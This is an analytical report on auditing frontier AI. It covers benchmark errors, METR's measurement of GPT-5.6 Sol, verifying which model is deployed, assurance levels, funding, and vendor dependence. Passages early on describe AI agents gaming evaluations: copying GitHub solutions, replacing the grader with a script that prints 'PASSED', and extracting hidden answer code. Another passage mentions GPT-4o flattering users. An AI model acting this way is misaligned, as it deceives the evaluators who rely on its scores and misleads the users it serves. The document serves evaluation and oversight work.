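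Dan and colleagues also closed several ways to cheat. One frontier model had copied solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those once the researchers blocked the site. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because of such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The old set-up graded the work in the same sandbox where the agent had done it, so an agent could get full marks by replacing the sandbox's Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". The new version grades every solution on a clean copy.

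Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 per cent of the repaired tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2 per cent. The models may still have solved some tasks from memory, because the original solutions are older than the models. But the repairs also turned some failures into successes. In a test of dangerous abilities, wrongly failing a model is worse than wrongly passing one, because the developer may conclude that the model is harmless.

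Reviewers can disagree about whether an instruction is fair, so it helps to have evidence that others can rerun. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of the grading software in several benchmarks, counts a fault only if the researchers ran an example that made the real grader go wrong. In τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, they confirmed faults in 57 of 146 tasks. In 24 of these, an agent that did nothing would pass the check of the final database.

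### The correction of FrontierMath

Epoch AI found even more errors in its own benchmark, FrontierMath. On 11 May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. By then it had found errors in 42 per cent of the original 350 problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 135 and removed 12. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 58 per cent on the old version.

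The correction came about 18 months after OpenAI announced o3's score on the benchmark. The delay may be partly because Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private. It has published only 12, so outsiders can't check the rest for mistakes. By contrast, anyone could download and criticise the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes BenchRisk, his colleague Sean McGregor's method for rating benchmarks. An auditor bound to secrecy could apply it to a company's internal tests and vouch for their quality without revealing the questions.

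### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR had trouble estimating the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, known as its "50 per cent time horizon", because the model cheated so often. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. On one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

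The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each method has a serious flaw. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may only have preferred a shortcut. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. That is why the upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work.

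METR (2026) published all three figures and said it considered none of them robust. Other evaluators should do the same when the result depends on the scoring rule. If METR had reported only 11.3 hours, readers would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement does little to support it.

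### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A developer can change a model without changing its name. In April 2025 users noticed that GPT-4o had begun to flatter them. OpenAI blamed a training update and reversed it within four days, but called the model GPT-4o throughout. Researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) use this case in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* to argue that many safety findings are tied to a model's name instead of an identifiable system.

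The weights are only part of that system. A company can also change the background instructions, the safety filters, the search tools or the software that runs the model, and it may serve different versions to different customers. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but an evaluator who tests before release cannot prove through ordinary API access that a checkpoint is the one customers will get.

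Ristea and Mavroudis tested the best identifier they could find, a "system fingerprint" that OpenAI's older API attaches to each answer. Between March and May 2026 they sent the same prompt to six model names and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Four of the names included a date, which is supposed to fix the version. Even the most stable of these returned 37 different fingerprints, and its most common one appeared in only 18.8 per cent of answers. The undated name gpt-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints.

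These figures show that an auditor can't use the fingerprint to confirm a model's identity. OpenAI may not have kept changing the weights, since a fingerprint may change when a request goes to a different kind of chip, and OpenAI doesn't say exactly what the fingerprint covers. OpenAI has since marked the field as obsolete and left it out of its newer API.

### Linking a result to a model

The hashes and secure enclaves described earlier could also connect a test result to a released model. The enclave would have to hash the background instructions and filter settings as well as the weights and software. The developer would then publish the hashes in a transparency log, a public record that it can't later change without detection. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes such a record, called a reference manifest, for AI systems that assess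 grant applications.

After release, the enclave hashes the model again. Hashing a huge file for every question would be slow, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does it once at start-up and attaches the hash to all later answers. The chip signs each answer together with the question and the model's hash. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses similar signatures to prove that a safety filter ran. A user who wants to check an answer also sends a random number, which the signature must include, so the company can't reuse an old signature. If the hashes match those in the public log, the answer came from the tested model.

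A matching hash shows only that the hashed parts are unchanged. If the developer hashes the weights but not the filters, it can weaken the filters without changing the hash. A hash also changes completely after a harmless bug fix, so an auditor can't use it to judge whether a change matters. Separate hashes for each part would at least show which part changed. Customers need to be able to check signatures too, or a dishonest developer could send the auditor's questions to the approved model and everyone else's to another.

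Signed logs, in which the company records which model, settings and safety policy produced each answer, would help after an incident. If each entry included a hash of the previous one, deleting an entry would break the chain of hashes. When xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of minors in late 2025, it was unclear which version was responsible and which one xAI later released as a fix. A signed log could have shown both, provided xAI had recorded every request.

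These methods have not gone much beyond small trials. The trial of secure enclaves with Anthropic and UK AISI used a model from 2019. Google and Amazon rent out machines with enclaves, but according to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither company's service for querying AI models lets customers verify that an answer came from an enclave. The paper suggests that companies could adapt the technology within two or three years if a regulator required it. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey from November, still lists proving a closed model's identity at commercial scale as an open problem.

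Until then, evaluators can compare how the model behaves before and after release. One published method, which Ristea and Mavroudis cite, uses eight questions to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy. Small changes within one version are harder to detect. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of 500 harmful requests before release and 84 per cent afterwards. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, so the 6-point drop is probably real, but a 2-point drop could easily be chance. A company that knew the questions could tune the model to answer them as before, so evaluators should keep them secret and send them from ordinary customer accounts.

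### What each AI Assurance Level means

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the system it examined and still lead to the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, an auditor may correctly find that the flagship product is well protected, while an internal model outside the audit has wider permissions and is much riskier. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), each with more access than the one below, to show how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions.

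| Level | Scope and duration | Main access | What the auditor can detect | What could still deceive the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system; a few weeks to a few months | Several versions through an API, chain of thought, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
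| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices; months | Partial access to internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, policies that staff don't follow | Hidden training runs, sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | The whole company; several years | All models' internals, computing records, internal safety messages | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Tampered monitoring, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
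| AAL-4, very high | The whole company; continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor relies mostly on what the company tells it. At AAL-2 it relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the released model is the one it examined. The auditor still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy a reader who assumes the opposite, such as a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty.

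Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon. The AAL-4 date looks optimistic because that level depends on a kind of signed hardware evidence that companies don't yet offer.

### Two assessments on the scale

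METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol belongs at AAL-1. METR had API access to the final checkpoint and to a version without safeguards, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and shared information about internal incidents. This closely matches the access AAL-1 calls for, though METR mentions neither log-probabilities nor staff interviews. The evaluation falls short of AAL-2 because METR doesn't report repeating OpenAI's internal tests or checking the company's answers against its records.

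OpenAI also had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The assurance scale mainly covers what an auditor can find out, so an audit report should state separately who could have blocked its publication.

The six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack is harder to assign to a level. The investigators' access to internal transcripts was closer to AAL-2, but Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators were limited to seven questions agreed in advance. They also lacked access to the main model, which even AAL-1 would normally include.

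AAL-1 is the fairest rating, because the conclusions depend on OpenAI having supplied the right transcripts. The investigators caught one gap in the data but could not have ruled out a deliberate omission. This matches the description of the lower levels, where auditors may catch honest errors but are less likely to catch fraud.

Apollo Research's longer and deeper assignment at OpenAI comes closer to AAL-2, but that level also requires interviews across several departments and records of how managers made decisions. The published terms provide for neither.

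### Who checks the auditors

The higher levels require more of the auditor as well as the company. A single evaluation organisation can carry out an AAL-1 audit. For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues want an accredited lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists in fields such as biosafety and computer security. At AAL-3, several accredited auditors would share the work, and an oversight body could inspect the audit itself.

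Accreditation means a recognised body has tested an auditor's competence and can withdraw its approval. Brundage and colleagues proposed an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with different grades and endorsements for particular specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American nonprofit that inspects the work of financial auditors. Congress created the PCAOB after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies in the early 2000s. The AI version would also be a nonprofit, and the government would approve its standards.

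An accrediting body needs a standard to apply. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published one called AEF-1, which some of AVERI's staff helped write. Brundage calls it a "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one that would settle practical questions, such as when an auditor may see how a company trained its model. He also worries that growing demand could lead auditors to produce many poor audits to meet deadlines and make a profit.

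A public register like the one California plans will help companies find an auditor, but they can't learn much about the quality of an auditor's work from a name on a list. The register would be more useful if it also listed each auditor's past reports and any errors that later came to light.

The most direct check is to test the auditors. An accrediting body could give them models with planted flaws, like those in the AuditBench experiments, and count how many they find. The test would need many models, because if an auditor finds nine flaws out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent. The body could also ask a second team to repeat part of a real audit without seeing the first team's results. The developer would need to keep the tested checkpoint and the transcripts, so contracts that provide for their early destruction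 would have to change.

### Whether the science is ready for audit opinions

Some of the evidence above supports the objection that AI testing is too immature for anyone to issue audit opinions. Two respected benchmarks had errors in roughly a third or more of their questions, and METR's estimate for one model varied more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with bank records, but there is no equivalent record of what a model can do. A formal opinion could make a weak measurement look reliable, and the public may read "audited" as "safe" even if the opinion states its limits.

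Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-1 assessment wouldn't count as an audit under some other fields' standards, but argue that it still provides better evidence than a company's own assessment. Auditors can also check many useful claims without relying on the science of measuring models, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, reported all the results and followed its own rules before release. Auditors in other industries have long experience of checking records and conduct in this way.

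The objection is therefore strong against an opinion that a model is safe, but weak against an opinion that a company did what it said. For now, auditors should give formal opinions only of the second kind and report measurements of a model's abilities separately, with their uncertainty. They also need to be able to decline to give an opinion. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence may issue a "disclaimer of opinion", which formally states that the auditor can't reach a conclusion. Apollo Research did something similar when it gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. A standard for AI audits should allow such statements and require the company to publish them.

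## Payment, ownership and dependence on one vendor

An auditor that declines to give an opinion, or gives a harsh one, may lose the client. How much this matters depends on where the auditor's money comes from, who owns it and who decides whether to invite it back. Developers worry that a vendor they can't easily replace may raise its prices, close down or be acquired by a competitor.

### What each source of money rewards

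*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outside organisations ran the other 166 or so. The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports them. Some of these evaluators receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. More may do so than the study found, because it could count only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose.

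| Who pays | Who usually picks the evaluator | What the arrangement rewards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Prompt, useful work, and reports the client can live with | Accenture at Anthropic |
| Donors | The developer and the evaluator, by agreement | Work on the risks that concern the donors | METR |
| Government | The developer and the government, if testing is voluntary | Work that serves the government's priorities | UK AISI |
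| A pooled fund or levy | The fund's managers, if the rules allow | Whatever the managers check | Proposals only |
| An insurer | The insurer | Accurate estimates of the losses it covers | Proposals only |

An advantage of developer fees is that they grow with the amount of testing developers want. But evaluators may start competing to please the developers who pay them. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping" of the kind seen in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the older example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. They also note that an evaluator's staff may have ties to AI companies that a contract won't show. Staff may have come from an AI company and still own shares they can't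 yet sell, or may hope to work for the company they are evaluating.

A tester funded by donations doesn't depend on its clients' money, but its donors' views influence its work. A donor who fears that AI will escape human control will probably pay for tests of that risk before tests of, say, biased hiring. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

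Public money can support a much larger organisation. Brundage and colleagues put UK AISI's annual funding at £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100, compared with 15 to 20 people at Apollo Research. But a government that wants AI companies to build offices and data centres in its country has its own reason to avoid offending them, and a new government can cut the budget.

With a pooled fund, evaluators are not paid directly by the companies whose models they test. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into. They were inspired by Germany, where a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to set up a joint inspection association. This was the beginning of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices. The sums needed are modest. If developers with combined revenue of $100 billion paid a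 levy of 0.1 per cent, the fund would receive $100 million a year, more than METR's recent $71 million in commitments.

Insurers have a direct interest in accurate results because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But that interest ends at the policy limit. An insurer that will pay at most $500 million has no financial reason to find out whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion, and frontier testing is mostly about the largest disasters. Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend any payment model because there is little evidence on how the alternatives work in practice.

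### Who chooses the evaluator

Changing who pays achieves little if the developer still picks the evaluator. Suppose five organisations could test a model, and their chances of finding and reporting a particular fault are 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 per cent. If someone assigns one at random, the chance that the fault is reported is 70 per cent. A developer that always picks the most lenient evaluator lowers that chance to 50 per cent, even if it pays no one and requests no changes to the report.

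Developers currently choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this raises concerns about the evaluators' independence. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and staff to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor.

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants governments to license the organisations that verify AI companies' safety. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and approve whatever they are shown. Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act's provisions on these organisations, and OpenAI has told one of the bill's sponsors that it supports the idea. A licence would give evaluators something to lose by being too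 lenient, but developers could still pick the most lenient licence holder. A regulator would therefore also have to assign the evaluators or at least draw up a short list.

### Accenture inside Anthropic

Accenture is a consulting company that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. In December 2025 it formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude. According to Anthropic (2025), about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025).

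On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators, Anthropic named Accenture as the first. Faculty leads the work, which Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes as evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. That figure is not Accenture's fee, and the companies could spend much of it on hiring and training.

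Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. It says the work is important and urgent enough to justify this, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that Anthropic had already proposed such funding in a policy framework in June. Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how large organisations use AI. The arrangement is not exclusive. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic will add other evaluators and Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

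On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed the public letter on embedded evaluators mentioned earlier. The letter sets financial conditions as well as conditions on control of findings. Under the financial conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds.

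Accenture appears to meet the condition on ownership, and nothing suggests that its fee depends on its findings. It almost certainly fails the condition on other business, as Tom's Guide also suggests. The letter doesn't forbid an evaluator from accepting a developer's fee, so the direct payment matters less than the business group. Accenture earns money by persuading companies to use Claude and helping them do it, so a report from Faculty that Claude was unsafe for some kinds of office work could hurt Accenture's sales. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position at Enron, and after that scandal the United States barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

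Anthropic's case is still stronger than it may look. Nonprofits such as METR are too small to keep evaluators at every large developer all year. Most firms large enough to do so probably also advise clients on AI, so a strict reading of the letter would exclude nearly all of these firms. Accenture's size also offers some protection, because it can survive losing one evaluation contract more easily than a small nonprofit that depends on a few developers for its work.

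Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Several changes would make the arrangement easier to trust. Accenture could start by publishing its total revenue from Anthropic, which would take little effort. Pay and promotion for Faculty's staff could be independent of Claude sales. Anthropic could commit to a fixed term, so that it can't end the contract after a bad report, and let its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the appointment.

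### METR's unpaid work

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. It also assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, focusing on whether the model could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

METR works without pay, which removes one reason to please the client, but it still needs the client's permission to test its models again. As described earlier, METR has acknowledged that concern about future access affected how it wrote two of its reports. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors also have to ask whether they will stop getting work after an unfavourable report. METR has no fees to lose, but it would have little to do if no developer gave it access.

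Free work can also come with free resources, such as the $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators. When Adan and colleagues judge who controls an evaluation, they count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled the design of a test were at most partly independent if someone else controlled the computers, data, funding and model access.

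An evaluator would need considerable money to do without such credits. If METR had bought $400,000 of computing for each of ten investigations a year, it would have spent $4 million, more than a quarter of the contributions it received in 2024. A pooled fund could pay for computing as well as salaries.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

Evaluators have begun to agree on minimum conditions for their work. Eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025: Transluce, METR, RAND, AVERI, SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs and a Princeton research group. According to Adan and colleagues, the Forum's AEF-1 standard requires an evaluator to have at least open-ended query access to the model, and ideally access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over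 the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The standard also requires the evaluator to be open about its methods.

A developer can use AEF-1 as a checklist for a contract, and a reader can use it to judge a report. A three-day evaluation would probably fail simply because it is too short. However, AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. An evaluator could meet every condition in March, publish findings the developer dislikes, and not be invited back in June. Adan and colleagues therefore treat an evaluator's ability to continue from one model to the next as part of independence. A contract could allow this by covering the next three major releases instead of one.

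### When a competitor owns the vendor

Ownership can compromise a vendor even if its fees come from elsewhere. The most complicated case so far is Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested about $1 million in 2025. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Mowshowitz repeats the report that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable in some other way. Goodfire then agreed to put its researchers inside OpenAI.

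Goodfire, in which Anthropic holds shares, will therefore see signals from the middle of OpenAI's training runs. A stake bought for $1 million probably gives Anthropic very little influence, and there is no sign that Goodfire shares customers' secrets with its investors. But shareholders often receive regular reports on a company's work, so OpenAI's contract should bar Goodfire from including OpenAI's information in those reports. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, every other developer using Goodfire's tools would have had a worse version of the same problem.

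Customers may leave a vendor when a competitor of theirs buys a stake in it. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer, was soon planning to leave, and OpenAI wound down its work with the company. Most of Scale's work for them was preparing training data, but AI developers have the same reason to worry about a testing vendor, which learns what their next models can and can't do.

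In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, which made software for tracking training runs. Neptune gave its other customers a few months to move before it closed the service to them. In March 2026 OpenAI announced the purchase of Promptfoo, a tool for testing the security of AI applications, and said the open-source version would continue. Users who run that version on their own machines can keep a copy whatever OpenAI decides later, but customers who rely on a hosted service depend on its owner to keep it running.

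### How lock-in arises

A developer usually comes to depend on one vendor through small conveniences, without deciding to. For example, a vendor's hosted tool may store transcripts in its own format, with its own names for tool calls, errors and scores. After two years, the developer could have 100,000 transcripts that only this tool can display properly. Even if the raw text is easy to export, the developer can easily lose the links between a score, the judge's explanation and the exact message it refers to.

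Probes create a different kind of dependence. A probe trained on one model is of little use on the next, because the activations differ. If the vendor keeps the labelled passages and the training code, the developer has to return to that vendor for every new model. Keeping its own copy costs the developer little by comparison. Labelling 3,000 passages at five minutes each takes 250 hours, or $15,000 at $60 an hour, and the labels can be reused with any model.

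A vendor's scores make it harder for a developer to switch vendors than its software does. A result of 56 per cent on one vendor's hacking suite can't be compared with 56 per cent on another's, because the tasks, tools and number of attempts differ. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that the sources of variation multiply as tests move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. A developer whose safety policy mentions a score on one suite may feel unable to change vendors without rewriting the policy.

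A vendor's staff are often the hardest part to replace. Suppose a new vendor's staff need six weeks of background checks and then four weeks to learn the developer's systems. Those 70 days are nearly two-thirds of the roughly 110 days that Gomez and colleagues estimated between major releases. A developer that falls out with its vendor a month before a release will probably keep working with it anyway.

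### One vendor for four developers

Because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all relied on Irregular to test their models, one mistake, an open internet connection, affected all four. The Next Web argues that this concentration was the real risk, more than the connection itself. That goes too far, since an open connection would have been dangerous even with a single client.

Suppose any vendor has a 5 per cent chance each year of making a serious mistake that affects all its clients. If four developers each use a different vendor, and the vendors' mistakes are independent, the chance that all four developers are affected in the same year is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If they share a vendor, it is one in 20. An average of 0.2 developers are affected each year in both cases, but with a shared vendor all four are affected together, so none has unaffected results to compare with its own.

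A shared vendor can also spread a blind spot that harms nobody at the time. If the vendor's suite doesn't test for attacks on cloud services, four developers may report reassuring results in their system cards, and none will mention the gap. Readers would then treat four results from one suite as four separate pieces of evidence.

Sharing a vendor also has benefits. A vendor that tests every major model can compare them under the same conditions, and it needs to repair a fault only once. When Irregular learned of the open connection from Anthropic, it could warn its other clients, whereas four separate vendors might never have passed the warning on. Developers should share tests and warnings while making sure that more than one organisation can run the tests.

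OpenAI and Anthropic both say they will work with several evaluators, and OpenAI has started with four embedded assessors. Using several vendors provides a backup only if at least two can do the same job, and according to ITPro, OpenAI has given each assessor a different subject. If Transluce withdrew, none of the other three agreements would cover its review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

### What the remedies cost

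Open formats are the easiest protection against dependence on one vendor. A developer can run tests on an open harness such as Inspect, or require its vendor to deliver every transcript in a documented format after each run. It should try loading a few of these transcripts into another tool, because an untested export may be incomplete. This takes some engineering time, and the developer may lose features that work only in the vendor's software.

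Escrow protects against a vendor closing. A neutral company, the escrow agent, holds a copy of the vendor's software and test material and releases it if a listed event occurs, such as bankruptcy. The copy goes out of date unless the vendor updates it with every version. The escrow agent should send held-out questions to another evaluator, because releasing them to the developer would destroy their value.

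Hiring a second vendor gives the most protection and costs the most. Fees double if both vendors run every test, and twice as many outsiders learn the developer's secrets. A cheaper option is to give the second vendor about a fifth of the tests at each release. The second vendor's staff then stay vetted and familiar with the systems, and any large disagreement between the two vendors' results is a reason to investigate. The vendors should use different tasks and, where possible, different harnesses, because otherwise they may make the same mistakes.

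The contract should also say what happens when the relationship ends. The vendor should return the transcripts and labelled data, keep an encrypted copy for as long as anyone may need to recheck a result, and then delete it. The vendor should also continue the service long enough for the developer to test one more major model.

A change-of-control clause sets out the developer's rights as a customer if the vendor's ownership changes. A clause that applies only when someone buys a majority would not have covered Meta's purchase of 49 per cent of Scale AI. A better one would apply whenever another frontier developer acquires more than, say, 5 per cent or a seat on the board. It would let the customer leave without penalty and bar the acquirer's staff from seeing the customer's material until then. Vendors will resist this or charge for it, because a company whose customers can leave is worth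 less to a buyer.

### Replacing a test suite without breaking the trend

An imaginary developer has used one vendor's suite of 200 hacking tasks for two years. The developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model solves 60 per cent of them. The developer now wants to switch to another vendor, whose suite has 300 tasks. It runs both suites on its current model and the next one, with the same tools, time limits and number of attempts wherever the suites allow.

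| | Current model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Old suite (200 tasks) | 42% | 56% |
| New suite (300 tasks) | 30% | 43% |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Scores rose by 13 or 14 points on both suites. If the developer had switched suites between the models, it would have reported 42 per cent and then 43 per cent, and readers would have concluded that the model had hardly improved.

To join the two series, the developer needs a way to convert scores. Subtracting 12 or 13 points works for these two models but fails at the extremes. For example, a model that scored 5 per cent on the old suite would get a negative score on the new one. Using log-odds avoids this problem because they can take any value. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)). For the current model they are −0.32 on the old suite and −0.85 on the new one, a gap of 0.52 before rounding. An older model that scored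 20 per cent on the old suite has log-odds of −1.39. Subtracting 0.52 gives −1.91, which converts back to about 13 per cent on the new suite.

Testing the second model shows whether the gap is stable, which the developer could not have learned from the current model alone. The two gaps agree so closely partly by luck, because each has a standard error of about 0.19. If they had been 0.5 and 1.2, the suites might have been measuring different skills. The developer should then have read the transcripts to find out why the gaps differed, and reported two separate series.

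The developer also has to change its safety threshold. A score of 60 per cent on the old suite corresponds to about 47 per cent on the new one. If the developer changed suppliers but kept the threshold at 60 per cent, it would weaken its safety policy. A model that scored 55 per cent on the new suite would pass without stronger safeguards, although it would probably have scored about 67 per cent on the old one. Sampling error in all four scores means that the equivalent threshold could be anywhere from about 41 to 54 per cent. The true range is probably a little wider, because both models attempted the same tasks. A cautious developer would choose 41 per cent and explain the choice in its system card.

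If each suite costs $150,000 to run on one model, the overlap adds two runs, which cost $300,000. The next model may also be four months away, so a vendor that gives 90 days' notice could be gone before the developer can test that model. In that case the developer can run the new suite on its current model and the one before, since it already has old-suite scores for both. It can do this only if it kept the earlier model's checkpoint and settings, and a working copy of the software that ran it.
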